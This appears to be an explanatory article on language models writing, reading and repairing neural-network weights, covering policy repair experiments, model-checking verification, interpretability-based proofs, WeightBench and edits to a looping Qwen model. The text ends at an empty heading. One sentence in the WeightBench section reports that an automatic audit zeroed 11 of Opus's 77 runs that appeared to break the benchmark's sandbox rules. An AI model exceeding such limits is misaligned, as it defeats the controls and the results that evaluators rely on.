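An invented example shows how a language model can write a policy directly as numbers. The rule takes two whole-number features and chooses action a if feature 1 is at least 3 and feature 2 is at least 2, and action b otherwise. The network uses ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and replace any negative total with zero.

```
u1 = relu(x1 - 2)        u2 = relu(x1 - 3)
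u3 = relu(x2 - 1)        u4 = relu(x2 - 2)

v  = relu(u1 - u2 + u3 - u4 - 1)

score_a = v
score_b = 0.5
```

The difference u1 − u2 is 0 when feature 1 is 2 or less, and 1 when it is 3 or more. The difference u3 − u4 does the same for the second test. Unit v adds the two results and subtracts 1, so it is 1 only if both tests pass. The network then chooses the action with the higher score.

| Input | u1 − u2 | u3 − u4 | v | Action |
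|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 5, x2 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | a |
| x1 = 7, x2 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | b |

The second input shows why each test needs two units. With u1 and u3 alone, v would be 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, and the large value of feature 1 would make up for the failed test on feature 2.

If the features can be decimals, these weights give the wrong answer near the threshold. When feature 1 is 2.6 and feature 2 is 2, v is 0.6 and the network chooses a. Larger weights make the switch sharper. For example, relu(1000·x1 − 2999) − relu(1000·x1 − 3000) rises from 0 to 1 between 2.999 and 3.

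The rule uses 15 non-zero numbers. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and three actions, the other 4,532 weights could all be zero.

### Two broken policies, ten replies

Kundu ran the replication with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote the grading rules for each experiment before the first call to the model. The repair experiment used two policies that never succeeded. One, a MountainCar policy, earned reward for any rightward movement during training and learned to push right at every step, so it never built up the momentum to climb the hill. The other, a LunarLander policy, hovered until time ran out because its training had penalized landing as heavily as crashing.

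Claude received each game's source code, the weights and a record of one failed episode, but no information about the training rewards. It made five separate attempts per policy, at an average cost of about 31 cents each. An attempt counted as a repair if the edited network succeeded in at least 90 percent of 1,024 episodes.

| | MountainCar | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Success before the edit | 0% | 0% |
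| Success after the best edit | 100% | 85.6% |
| Success after the median edit | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| Weights changed in the best edit | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Success of a known hand-written rule | 100% | 80.3% |

All five MountainCar edits passed the 90 percent mark and none of the LunarLander edits did, although three of them beat the hand-written rule.

Every MountainCar edit turned one hidden unit into a detector for the car's direction by setting its output to tanh(1000 × velocity). The tanh function levels off at −1 and +1, so even a velocity of 0.003 gives 0.995. The following layers turn this into a high score for pushing the way the car is already moving. As a program, the edited policy is roughly this:

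```
if velocity > 0:  push right
if velocity < 0:  push left
```

The nine-coefficient MountainCar policy by Kohler and colleagues does much the same thing.

For LunarLander, Claude rebuilt the Gymnasium controller that it also reproduces when writing a policy from scratch. The prompt mentioned this controller in one line but did not include its code, so Claude had to recall it and translate its if-else rules into tanh units without testing the result. The edited networks agreed with the published controller in 86 to 90 percent of the states they visited.

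### Written networks are programs in another notation

The networks that language models write from scratch are built in the same way. Claude's CartPole policy has 4,610 weights, of which only six are not zero. It computes a single sum from the cart's position $x$ and speed $\dot{x}$ and the pole's angle $\theta$ and turning speed $\dot{\theta}$:

$$s = 1.0\,x + 1.7\,\dot{x} + 19\,\theta + 3.5\,\dot{\theta}$$

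The sign of $s$ determines the direction of the push, and the policy reached the maximum score of 500 in every test episode. This is a textbook controller, and the language model's output included the name of the standard method for computing its coefficients.

Astra's Breakout network uses 815 of its 20,486 weights. To find out what these do, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each separately produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network has no connection to the bricks. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land after bouncing off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Codex used the same landing rule in its Breakout program.

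This translation is much more faithful than distillation, which usually gives an approximate copy. It worked because the written network already contained a short program. A PPO network for the same game uses nearly all of its weights, which have a typical size of 0.08, so it contains no such program to extract.

The models can sometimes write a working policy without having memorized a solution. Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's network for the normal game scored almost nothing on them, but the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515, so Astra must have worked from the source code it received.

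Recall matters more when the prompt leaves something out. Kundu asked Claude to write a policy that plays the original Atari Breakout from the console's 128 bytes of memory, without saying what any byte meant. Claude used the correct bytes for the ball and the paddle because it remembered a published list. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself up, the rule Claude derived from the physics scored −172.8 at best, well below the −90.8 that PPO reached after 100,000 steps.

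When Claude could test its Acrobot network in five batches of 32 episodes, it found that it had reversed the direction of the push, and the score rose to −84.8. With up to 25 batches on LunarLander, its policy moved away from the published controller and outscored it, 277.4 to 256.6.

In the same experiment, Claude's final policy for Atari Breakout scored 0 in all 100 evaluation games, while an earlier version would have scored 31.7. Claude had used its last batch to discover a sign error, then changed the weights and submitted them untested. The change made the policy do nothing instead of pressing the button that serves the ball. Such a mistake is even harder to notice when editing weights by hand than when editing code, because a wrong sign among thousands of numbers looks like any other.

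The Go network is the largest policy in either study, with about 1.48 million weights. Kundu gave Claude the rules of the game on a 9 by 9 board, and Claude wrote Python code that filled in the weights. The first five layers pass the positions of the stones forward unchanged, along with a score for each of the 81 points, and each layer adds to those scores. For example, one kind of unit outputs exactly 1 when a neighbouring group of enemy stones has only one free point left and can be captured. At most 2 percent of the weights are nonzero.

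Claude wrote a network without seeing it play, and the network won 93.8 and 87.5 percent of its games against two small PPO networks and 85.2 percent against a PPO network of its own size. The last result is weak evidence of playing strength because that opponent had trained on 0.71 million games, compared with 20 million for the one in the original study, and a simple bot that captures stones when it can won 42 percent of its games against it. More practice didn't reliably improve Claude's network. The version written with 50 batches of practice games averaged 90.2 percent against the three opponents, and the one written with none averaged 88.8 percent.

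### The same policy as code and as weights

If the networks that language models write are really programs, asking for the program directly may be simpler. Goworek and colleagues gave several models two versions of the same prompt, one asking for weights and the other for Python code.

| Model | Game | Score as code | Score as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Breakout | 580 | About 31 |
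| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asterix | 301 | About 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Breakout | 129 | Below 5 |

These models could write programs that played the games, but could not put the same skill into weights. Astra, released in September 2026, did better, with networks that scored half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Every model tested still scored higher with code than with weights.

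MinAtar games are public, so models may have already learned good strategies for them. To avoid this problem, Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, made 20 unpublished families of puzzle-like games. The models read each game's source code, with the final test levels removed, and then wrote a Python player, the weights for a network with a fixed architecture, or a network of their own design. The table gives the range for the four strongest models on the unseen levels.

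| What the model wrote | Episodes solved |
|---|---|
| Python program | 97–100% |
| Network of its own design | 68–90% |
| Weights for a fixed network of 57,289 parameters | 33–56% |

The gap between programs and the fixed network grew as the games got harder. In the networks that the models designed, 93 percent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90 percent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. These networks solved an average of 79 percent of episodes. When Lehmann asked for ordinary code under similar limits on loops and computation, the code solved 91 percent.

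Weights written by the language models did far better than trained weights in the fixed network. When trained on the levels the language models had seen, the network had a success rate of at most 11 percent on new levels. Changing how a game was drawn lowered the trained networks' success rates by 34 to 79 points even on familiar levels, and those of the written networks by no more than 8. But the language models had read each game's rules in its source code, while the trained networks had only a few dozen starting positions to learn from, so the comparison mostly shows how much the source code helped.

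In Lehmann's tests, further training with PPO destroyed the written policies, even though one reason to want a policy as weights is that training could improve it. Random changes as large as PPO's first update were enough to remove most of the policies' success. When asked, two of three models could write weights that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update to those networks was also much larger and still broke them. The networks were so sensitive that slightly coarser rounding of the arithmetic changed the decisions of 11 out of 60. Lehmann tested networks that a model had written completely, so a trained network with a small written patch might survive further training better.

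Networks have a clearer advantage on tasks that nobody can reduce to a short program, but written weights also do worst on these tasks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and the network classified 49.6 percent of the test images correctly. Comparing each image with an average example of each digit gets 82 percent, and a trained network of the same size gets 96.7 percent.

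### Reading a network that training produced

A repair has to start from a trained network, whose weights follow no written plan. Both replications therefore tested how much a language model can work out from trained weights.

Kundu showed Claude four Atari policies and asked which game each had learned, without listing any candidates. Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It picked out the bytes of memory with the largest weights, which a separate calculation confirmed, then matched them to what it recalled about each game's memory. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but it recalled no list that fitted them and got the game wrong all five times.

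Language models often favor what they expect over conflicting evidence in the weights. In another test, Kundu added unused inputs and actions to four policies for simple control tasks so that they all had the same number of each and the network's shape would not reveal the task. Kundu mistakenly chose eight inputs and four actions, which is the shape of LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. The CartPole policy had two pairs of nearly identical actions, a clear sign of padding. Claude noticed the pairs every time but explained them as the lander's two side engines.

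Kundu changed the policy's shape to ten inputs and five actions, which happened to match another benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. The other seven replies were the only ones that mentioned unused inputs, and all seven named the right task. So the weights contained enough information to identify the task, but Claude usually settled on an answer before looking for it.

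Claude recognised all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as a control, so it was not simply guessing. Another control reordered the hidden units, which leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, but this proved too easy because every row still contained the same numbers. Goworek and colleagues used a stricter control, which shuffled the weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the original study's four game networks correctly in all 12 attempts when the weights were intact, but fell to chance when they were shuffled.

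Naming a familiar game requires less understanding than explaining how a policy plays it. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they had designed, Astra identified where objects appear on the board but mostly failed to identify what the actions do. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

Size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the models probably acquired these abilities by training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

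### Repairing the learned computation or replacing it

Kundu concludes that none of Claude's ten edits repaired what the MountainCar and LunarLander networks had learned. Nine disconnected the trained units, and the tenth left them in place but far outweighed their effect on the output. Claude could have written nearly the same controllers into an empty network, and in a separate experiment it did. Maier, a critic whom Goworek and colleagues cite, likewise describes writing a network from scratch as translating a hand-designed program into weights.

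The diagnoses were better than this suggests. Claude explained that the MountainCar policy's last layer always favoured pushing right, and that the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. It also said that the lander controls its vertical speed but barely responds to its height. Kundu checked the claim about the lander and found that a unit change in vertical speed affected the score for firing the main engine about 14 times as much as a unit change in height. The record of the failed episode may have helped Claude, but it also cited specific weights.

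Replacing the controller was arguably the right choice for these policies, because they had never succeeded and so had no working behaviour to preserve. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether Claude would have protected useful behaviour. Testing this would require a policy that mostly works and a regression test on the parts that already work.

The stalled car comes closer to such a case. Astra added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path gets the car over the ramp and then switches off, so the trained network drives the rest of the way. The fault is still in the network, but the new path takes over in the situation where the fault would do harm. The path resembles the rule that Kohler and colleagues placed at the top of their Seaquest program.

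The choice between the two approaches also seems to vary by model. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* cites Lehmann's observation that Astra rebuilt trained game policies when asked to repair them, while Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits. The pattern was closer to the reverse in the car and MountainCar experiments, so the task probably matters at least as much as the model. For both of Kundu's policies, there was a well-known controller that Claude could use instead.

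A fairer test of repair is to damage a working network in one place and ask the model to find the damage. Crayton (2026) did this in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, using recurrent networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games against an opponent. A medium-sized open model recovered the complete state machine behind a network in 62 of 66 replies. But it repaired only 4 of 18 damaged networks, and correctly predicted when the behaviour would first go wrong in only 5. It typically changed one of the two numbers that needed changing. A stronger model might do better, but this model's ability to read policies was not enough for it to repair them reliably.

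*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) gives the best example of a repair that kept the trained skill. A robot policy that follows written instructions could already perform the movements but did not connect some wordings with them. A language model changed only 65 rows of the policy's table that turns words into numbers. Success on new instructions with the same problem rose from 74.3 to 87.5 percent, and the outcome did not change for any of 430 instructions without it. The method did not extend to other kinds of failure. Of 13 searches for edits to fix those, 12 found none that passed, and the one edit that did pass failed when the researchers tested it again.

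## Proving that a repaired policy meets a requirement

Researchers judged nearly all the repairs described so far by running the repaired policy and counting successes. Kundu, for example, ran each edited network for 1,024 episodes. If a fault appears in only one episode in 1,000, a test of that length has about a 36 percent chance of missing it. Longer tests reduce this chance but never bring it to zero. Model checking instead uses a formal model of the environment to compute whether a policy satisfies a stated requirement. The computation covers every state the policy can reach, however rarely.

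### Computing a probability instead of estimating it

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the possible states, the starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Labels such as "goal" and "collision" mark the states that matter. An MDP also contains rewards, but verification doesn't need them.

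A fixed policy chooses one action in each state, so the next state depends only on the current state and chance. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

Take an invented robot that has to drive through a doorway. Its world has four states: start, doorway, goal and collision. From the start, the robot reaches the doorway with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. At the doorway it has two possible actions:

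| Action at the doorway | Reaches the goal | Rolls back to the start | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.004 |

The requirement is that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot has no collision until it reaches the goal. In PCTL, a formal language for such requirements, this is

$$P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg\,\text{collision}\;\,U\;\,\text{goal})$$

The U stands for "until". It requires the robot to reach the goal and avoid collisions on the way, so a robot that never moved would fail.

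The fast policy succeeds with probability 0.97 and fails the requirement. For the slow policy, let $x$ be the probability of success from the start and $y$ the probability from the doorway:

$$x = 0.9\,y + 0.1\,x \qquad\qquad y = 0.5 + 0.496\,x$$

The first equation gives $x = y$, and the second then gives $x = 0.5 / 0.504 \approx 0.992$, so the slow policy passes. Each attempt has a 0.4 percent risk of collision, and the robot needs about two attempts on average, so the total risk is about 0.8 percent. In a test of 1,024 episodes, this policy would typically collide about eight times. About one such test in five would show more than ten collisions by chance and wrongly reject the policy.

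### A language model that receives the model checker's result

A model checker solves equations like these for thousands or millions of states. Dennis Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, combined one called Storm with a language model that writes policies as weights, using the same kind of ReLU units as the invented rule in the previous section. The process has three steps:

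1. **Creation.** The language model receives the environment's code, the requirement and the shape of the network, and writes all the weights. It also lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends for each, and a script checks whether the network chooses those actions.
2. **Dataset repair.** Storm computes the best actions for every state in which the outcome is still open. The language model sees up to 200 states where the network chose something else, and edits the weights.
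3. **Model checking.** Storm computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If it is too low, the language model receives that probability, the network's choices in up to 200 reachable states and a record of one episode. It then edits the weights again.

Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each in three environments. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4 by 4 grid with holes. In the transporter task, a taxi with a small fuel tank must deliver two passengers. The third environment is a simplified stock market.

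In all 18 runs, the network had the highest possible probability of success as soon as it was created. That probability was 0.822 on Frozen Lake, where the agent slides sideways two-thirds of the time, and 1 in the other two environments. Two of the taxi networks reached it even though they chose a best action in only 39 percent of states, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome.

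Six more runs had a stricter requirement. The taxi had to complete both jobs and, until then, never have a passenger aboard while its fuel was below 4 units. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9 percent of states. Dataset repair raised that figure to 98.4 percent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. A single wrong action can have this effect if every episode passes through the state where it occurs. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model restored the probability to 1.

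This was the only one of the 24 runs in which the model checker's feedback led to a repair, so that step is almost untested. This repair was also easier than repairing a trained network, because the language model had written the weights itself and could read its own notes on what the units did. Gross suggests using the method on trained policies but did not try it.

The feedback doesn't identify the states that cause a failure, so the language model still has to find the fault, which the model in Crayton's experiment rarely managed. The models in Gross's experiments struggled even to write weights in the right format. In 40 of 95 answers, the network had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had a few rows too many or too few. A script caught these errors before Storm ran.

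### Meeting the requirement but missing the intention

Gross also checked the six taxi networks from the first experiment on a three-job version of the task. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Both failing networks had perfectly met the original requirement, which covered the taxi's behaviour only up to the second delivery.

An incomplete requirement can also make a useless policy look safe. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used language models as policies and computed their probability of falling into the water on Frozen Lake. This probability was between 0.96 and 0.98 for four models, 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and 0 for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. But Mistral's policy could reach only four states, too few to cross the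 grid, so it never reached the goal either.

An "until" requirement would have exposed the fault in Mistral's policy, but the original four-rule DoorKey agent is harder to catch. It reaches the green square whether the door is locked, closed but unlocked, or open, so it would pass a requirement to reach the square on those levels. Ruling out its detour for a useless key would require limiting the number of steps or forbidding it to fetch a key when the door is open, and anyone who thinks of adding such a condition has already found most of the fault. Nobody has a formula that captures everything people mean by aims such as driving considerately.

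### Why trees are easier to verify than networks

Storm needs only one action per state from a policy, so it doesn't matter whether the policy is a tree or a network. This works when the number of states is finite. If positions and speeds can take any value, a verifier has to check whole regions of states at once, so the form of the policy matters.

Each leaf of an ordinary decision tree covers a region with straight boundaries and gives the same action everywhere in it. Bastani and colleagues used this in 2018 to prove that their repaired 31-node policy for simplified Pong never loses. They expressed the ball's motion and the tree as linear inequalities. The Z3 solver then searched for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and doesn't return there within 40 steps, and found none. Because the same argument applies after each return, the proof covers games of any length. Each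 verification took less than five seconds.

Their other proofs cover less. The pole-balancing proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the Atari version of Pong, they had no formal model of the game, so they could not prove that the policy wins. Instead, they computed how far the inputs could change from a given state before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network trained on the same game, a verifier called Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

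Networks take longer to check because each ReLU unit either passes on its total or outputs zero. In a region of inputs where no unit switches between the two, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. If a unit could switch, an exact verifier may have to split the problem into two cases, so $n$ such units can produce up to $2^n$ cases. Gross's taxi networks have 64 hidden units, which gives about 18 billion billion combinations. Checking several steps of behaviour at once adds another copy of the network for each step.

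Modern verifiers avoid many of these splits by first computing rough limits on the network's output, then splitting only where those limits are too loose to show whether the requirement holds. This makes many practical cases manageable, but the worst case is still exponential. Verification can also guide training. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, covers methods that use the failures a verifier finds to train a controller that the verifier can prove safe.

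### How large the proofs have become

When the number of states is finite, a policy's size matters much less than the number of states it can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb could therefore verify language models with up to 7 billion parameters, though the largest Markov chain they completed had only 691 states. Running the language models took most of the time. A small model that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

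Their method also requires a policy without memory. If an agent remembers earlier steps, its memory becomes part of the state, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods for turning a recurrent network's memory into a finite set of states scale exponentially with the number of values it holds.

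Checkers can handle much larger environments when the policy runs quickly or when the checker computes the best or worst result over all policies. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) reports successfully checking an MDP with 100,663,296 states and 23 agents. Adding one more agent exhausted the computer's memory. Checking a Pokémon battle with only 31.5 million states also exhausted the memory, probably because the battle had about twice as many transitions between states.

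Holding the policy fixed while building the model can help, because the checker then includes only the states that policy reaches. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) notes that this can make verification possible when the full MDP is too large. But the number of possible states still multiplies with each added feature, so ten features with ten values each give 10 billion combinations.

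For continuous systems, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compared six verifiers on 12 standard control problems. The authors' own tool, CLIPPER, solved ten, more than any other. In six of those ten, it proved that the controller met the requirement. In the other four, the controller did not meet the requirement, and CLIPPER computed the range of states that the system could reach.

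The largest systems for which CLIPPER proved a requirement had six state variables, such as angles and speeds, and ran for up to 50 steps. None of the tools could prove the requirement for a quadrotor with 12 variables over 50 steps. The quadrotor may still be safe, because the tools calculate with a region somewhat larger than the one the system can actually reach. If that larger region touches an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive.

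The excess also grows with each step, and *Vancomycert* (2026) explains that this limits such tools to a fixed length of time. *Vancomycert* gets a guarantee without a time limit by proving that a drug-dosing system never leaves a safe region, much as Bastani and colleagues proved that the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen.

All of these proofs are about a formal model, which may differ from the real environment. For example, if someone modelled DoorKey from its training levels, where the door is always locked, the half-repaired agent would reach the green square with probability 1 in that model. In the real environment, it would still turn on the spot in front of a closed, unlocked door.

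A simplified model can still be useful for finding faults. *COOL-MC* (2026) describes a bridge-maintenance policy that leads to bridge failure with a probability of 3.55 percent, though this figure applies to real bridges only if the model's probabilities are right. The paper recommends building a small model of the essential parts of a larger environment, checking the policy there, and checking again after each change. If a check finds a fault, someone can then look for it in the full environment.

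### Turning an explanation of a network into a proof

Understanding how a network works can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each transformer receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. A computer can try all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, but doubling the range of numbers makes 16 times as many.

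The researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the inputs has little effect.

The next proof uses the network's structure to reduce the number of cases. If the network answers correctly on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the full sequences related to them. A still shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers together, using the fact that attention to a number rises with its size. The table gives averages for the 151 networks.

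| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher when the network matched the explanation more closely. The guaranteed accuracy therefore also measures how good an explanation is. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an interview about the research, discusses this use.

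The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. When Jason Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices separately, each error was small. But they could not rule out that the errors reinforced one another, and a guarantee that allowed for the worst case was useless. They expect the same problem in larger networks, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel out in practice.

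*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to networks that learn operations similar to adding hours on a clock. A better explanation of these networks led to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. In both studies, people had to devise the proofs by hand.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) presents a way to automate this step by turning any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. A crosscoder is an additional network that describes the activations of several layers with one list of features, most of which are inactive at any time. For language models of up to 124 million parameters that write children's stories, the method gave useful limits on the error within single layers but no useful guarantee for a whole model.

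Other researchers verify the explanation itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for circuits in vision networks that provably agree with the full network for every input in a chosen region. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff examined the simpler networks that researchers use to explain individual layers of language models. They calculated a limit on how far such a network could deviate from the real layer when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, an early language model, this limit grew in later layers. Retraining one of the simpler networks reduced the limit by about 90 percent, but only two or three of that network's 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest when synonyms were substituted. Ladner and Althoff had to analyse each layer separately because current verifiers cannot handle the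 full model.

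## What happens to reading and editing in language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As with a maze or Sokoban network, a person can print its weights, change its activations and test the result. But language models are harder to read and edit, partly because they have hundreds of millions of weights or more, while the policy networks described so far had at most a few million.

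### Why the methods for small agents meet new obstacles

The first obstacle is that features share neurons. In the maze network, channel 55 mostly followed the cheese. In a language model, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers explain this by superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons store three features like this:

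| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero erases feature A. It also weakens B and C by a quarter, because both partly depend on the same neuron.

Behaviours also depend on many weights in many places. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream, which all later layers read. An edit to an early layer can therefore change what every later layer does, and several layers may contribute to the same behaviour.

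The third obstacle is testing. The regression test for the DoorKey agent needed three kinds of level. Nobody can list everything people ask a language model to do, so testers check a few benchmarks and hope any side effect shows up in one of them.

### WeightBench: small networks and language models on one scale

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested how well language models can read and edit other networks. Its 42 tasks use networks that range from control policies with 2,000 parameters to language models with 7 billion. The editing model works in a closed environment that limits how often it may run the network and blocks gradient training.

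Each task gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$S = S^{+} \cdot e^{-2.23\,D} \cdot (1 - 0.1\,u) \cdot \left(1 - 0.1\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{budget}}}\right)$$

For a repair, $S^{+}$ is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. $D$ is the drop on a benchmark of other abilities, $u$ measures the size of the edit, and $E$ is the computation used. Suppose an edit achieves 60 percent of the possible improvement, lowers the other benchmark by 10 points, and uses half the budget for edit size and all the budget for computation. It scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.41. An edit that achieves no improvement scores zero, even if it is small.

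The table gives the average scores for three of the five models tested.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing a network from zeros | 6 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a network | 13 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network without data | 8 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

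The better models could read small networks and write working game policies without running them. The models were much worse at repairs, and when the damaged network was a language model, none came close to a repair made with gradient training. Four of the repair tasks involve a language model that gets stuck in reasoning loops. Opus scored above zero on three of these and Sonnet on one, while the other models that tried them scored zero on all four.

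The impossible edits require knowledge that the network never learned. The benchmark mixes them with difficult but possible edits, where the network has the skill but something blocks it. The three Claude models distinguished the two kinds about as well as random guessing would, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. An editor that can't tell them apart may use its whole budget looking for a repair that doesn't exist.

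Marasini and colleagues also define harder levels, on which the relevant quantity grows exponentially. In one task, the editor has to trace the network's logic to find neurons that can never become active, through 3 layers at the first level and 9 at the second, up to a maximum of 24. All the published scores come from the default level, so they don't yet show how quickly performance falls as a task gets harder. Comparing the rows of the table doesn't show this either, because the kind of task changes along with the size of the network.

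The scores are also lower bounds, because an automatic audit gave zero to any run that appeared to break the rules, including 11 of Opus's 77, and nobody had reviewed those runs. For half the tasks, the reference solution uses help that the editing model doesn't get, such as gradient training, so it shows that a good edit exists but not that anyone could find it under the benchmark's rules.

### Two different repairs of the same small language model

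The best-known repair of a language model by weight-space programming concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it usually gets stuck repeating itself. In Kundu's tests for *Same Fix, Different Weights*, 93.3 percent of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit. Every answer it finished was correct, so its score of 6.7 percent mostly reflected how rarely it finished.

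In the original experiment by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra could test its edits in up to 50 batches of practice problems. It traced the loops to one direction in the residual stream, to which layers 15 and 19 were adding. If $d$ is that direction, with length 1, and $w$ is the list of numbers that a neuron adds to the stream, the edit is

$$w' = w - (w \cdot d)\,d$$

The neuron no longer adds anything along $d$, but the rest of its output is unchanged. Astra made this change to 64 neurons in each of the two layers, which altered 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model.

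Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and similar budgets. In its longest run, Claude left the middle layers unchanged and edited only 6,144 weights at the output. One part of the edit made the model less likely to write "Wait", which it kept using to restart its reasoning, and more likely to write the marker that ends the reasoning. The other part multiplied the scores of all possible next tokens by 0.68.

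The table shows percentages. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 |
| Astra's edit | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude's edit | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 |
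| Only the scaling from Claude's edit | 20.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 79.0 |

The last row is Kundu's control for a much simpler explanation, that the effect comes from a change in temperature. A language model picks each token at random, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly it favours the highest score. The probability of a token with score $z$ is proportional to $e^{z/T}$. Multiplying every score by 0.6 at a temperature of 0.6, as Claude did in its two shorter runs, therefore has the same effect as raising the temperature to 1.

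Suppose the token that continues a loop scores 1.2 points more than the only alternative. At that step, the model has a 12 percent chance of leaving the loop at a temperature of 0.6 and a 23 percent chance at a temperature of 1. Scaling down the scores also gives more weight to a fixed penalty on tokens that have already appeared, so the control measures both effects together.

Across Claude's three runs, scaling alone accounted for 28 to 35 percent of the gain on MATH-500, about half of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. A user could get much of this improvement by changing the temperature setting. In a preliminary test, the unedited model scored 19.6 percent on MATH-500 at a temperature of 1. The changes to particular tokens added another 29 to 37 points on MATH-500, which was most of the gain on that benchmark.

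Neither edit seems to have taught the model any mathematics. Astra and Claude also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a weak model that rarely loops, and neither found an edit that helped. The edits to Qwen removed an obstacle, the kind of repair WeightBench calls possible, but the repairs were incomplete. After Claude's edits, at most 7 percent of answers ended in a repeating loop, but 29 to 39 percent still reached the limit with long reasoning that didn't repeat.

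### How much the choice of edit matters

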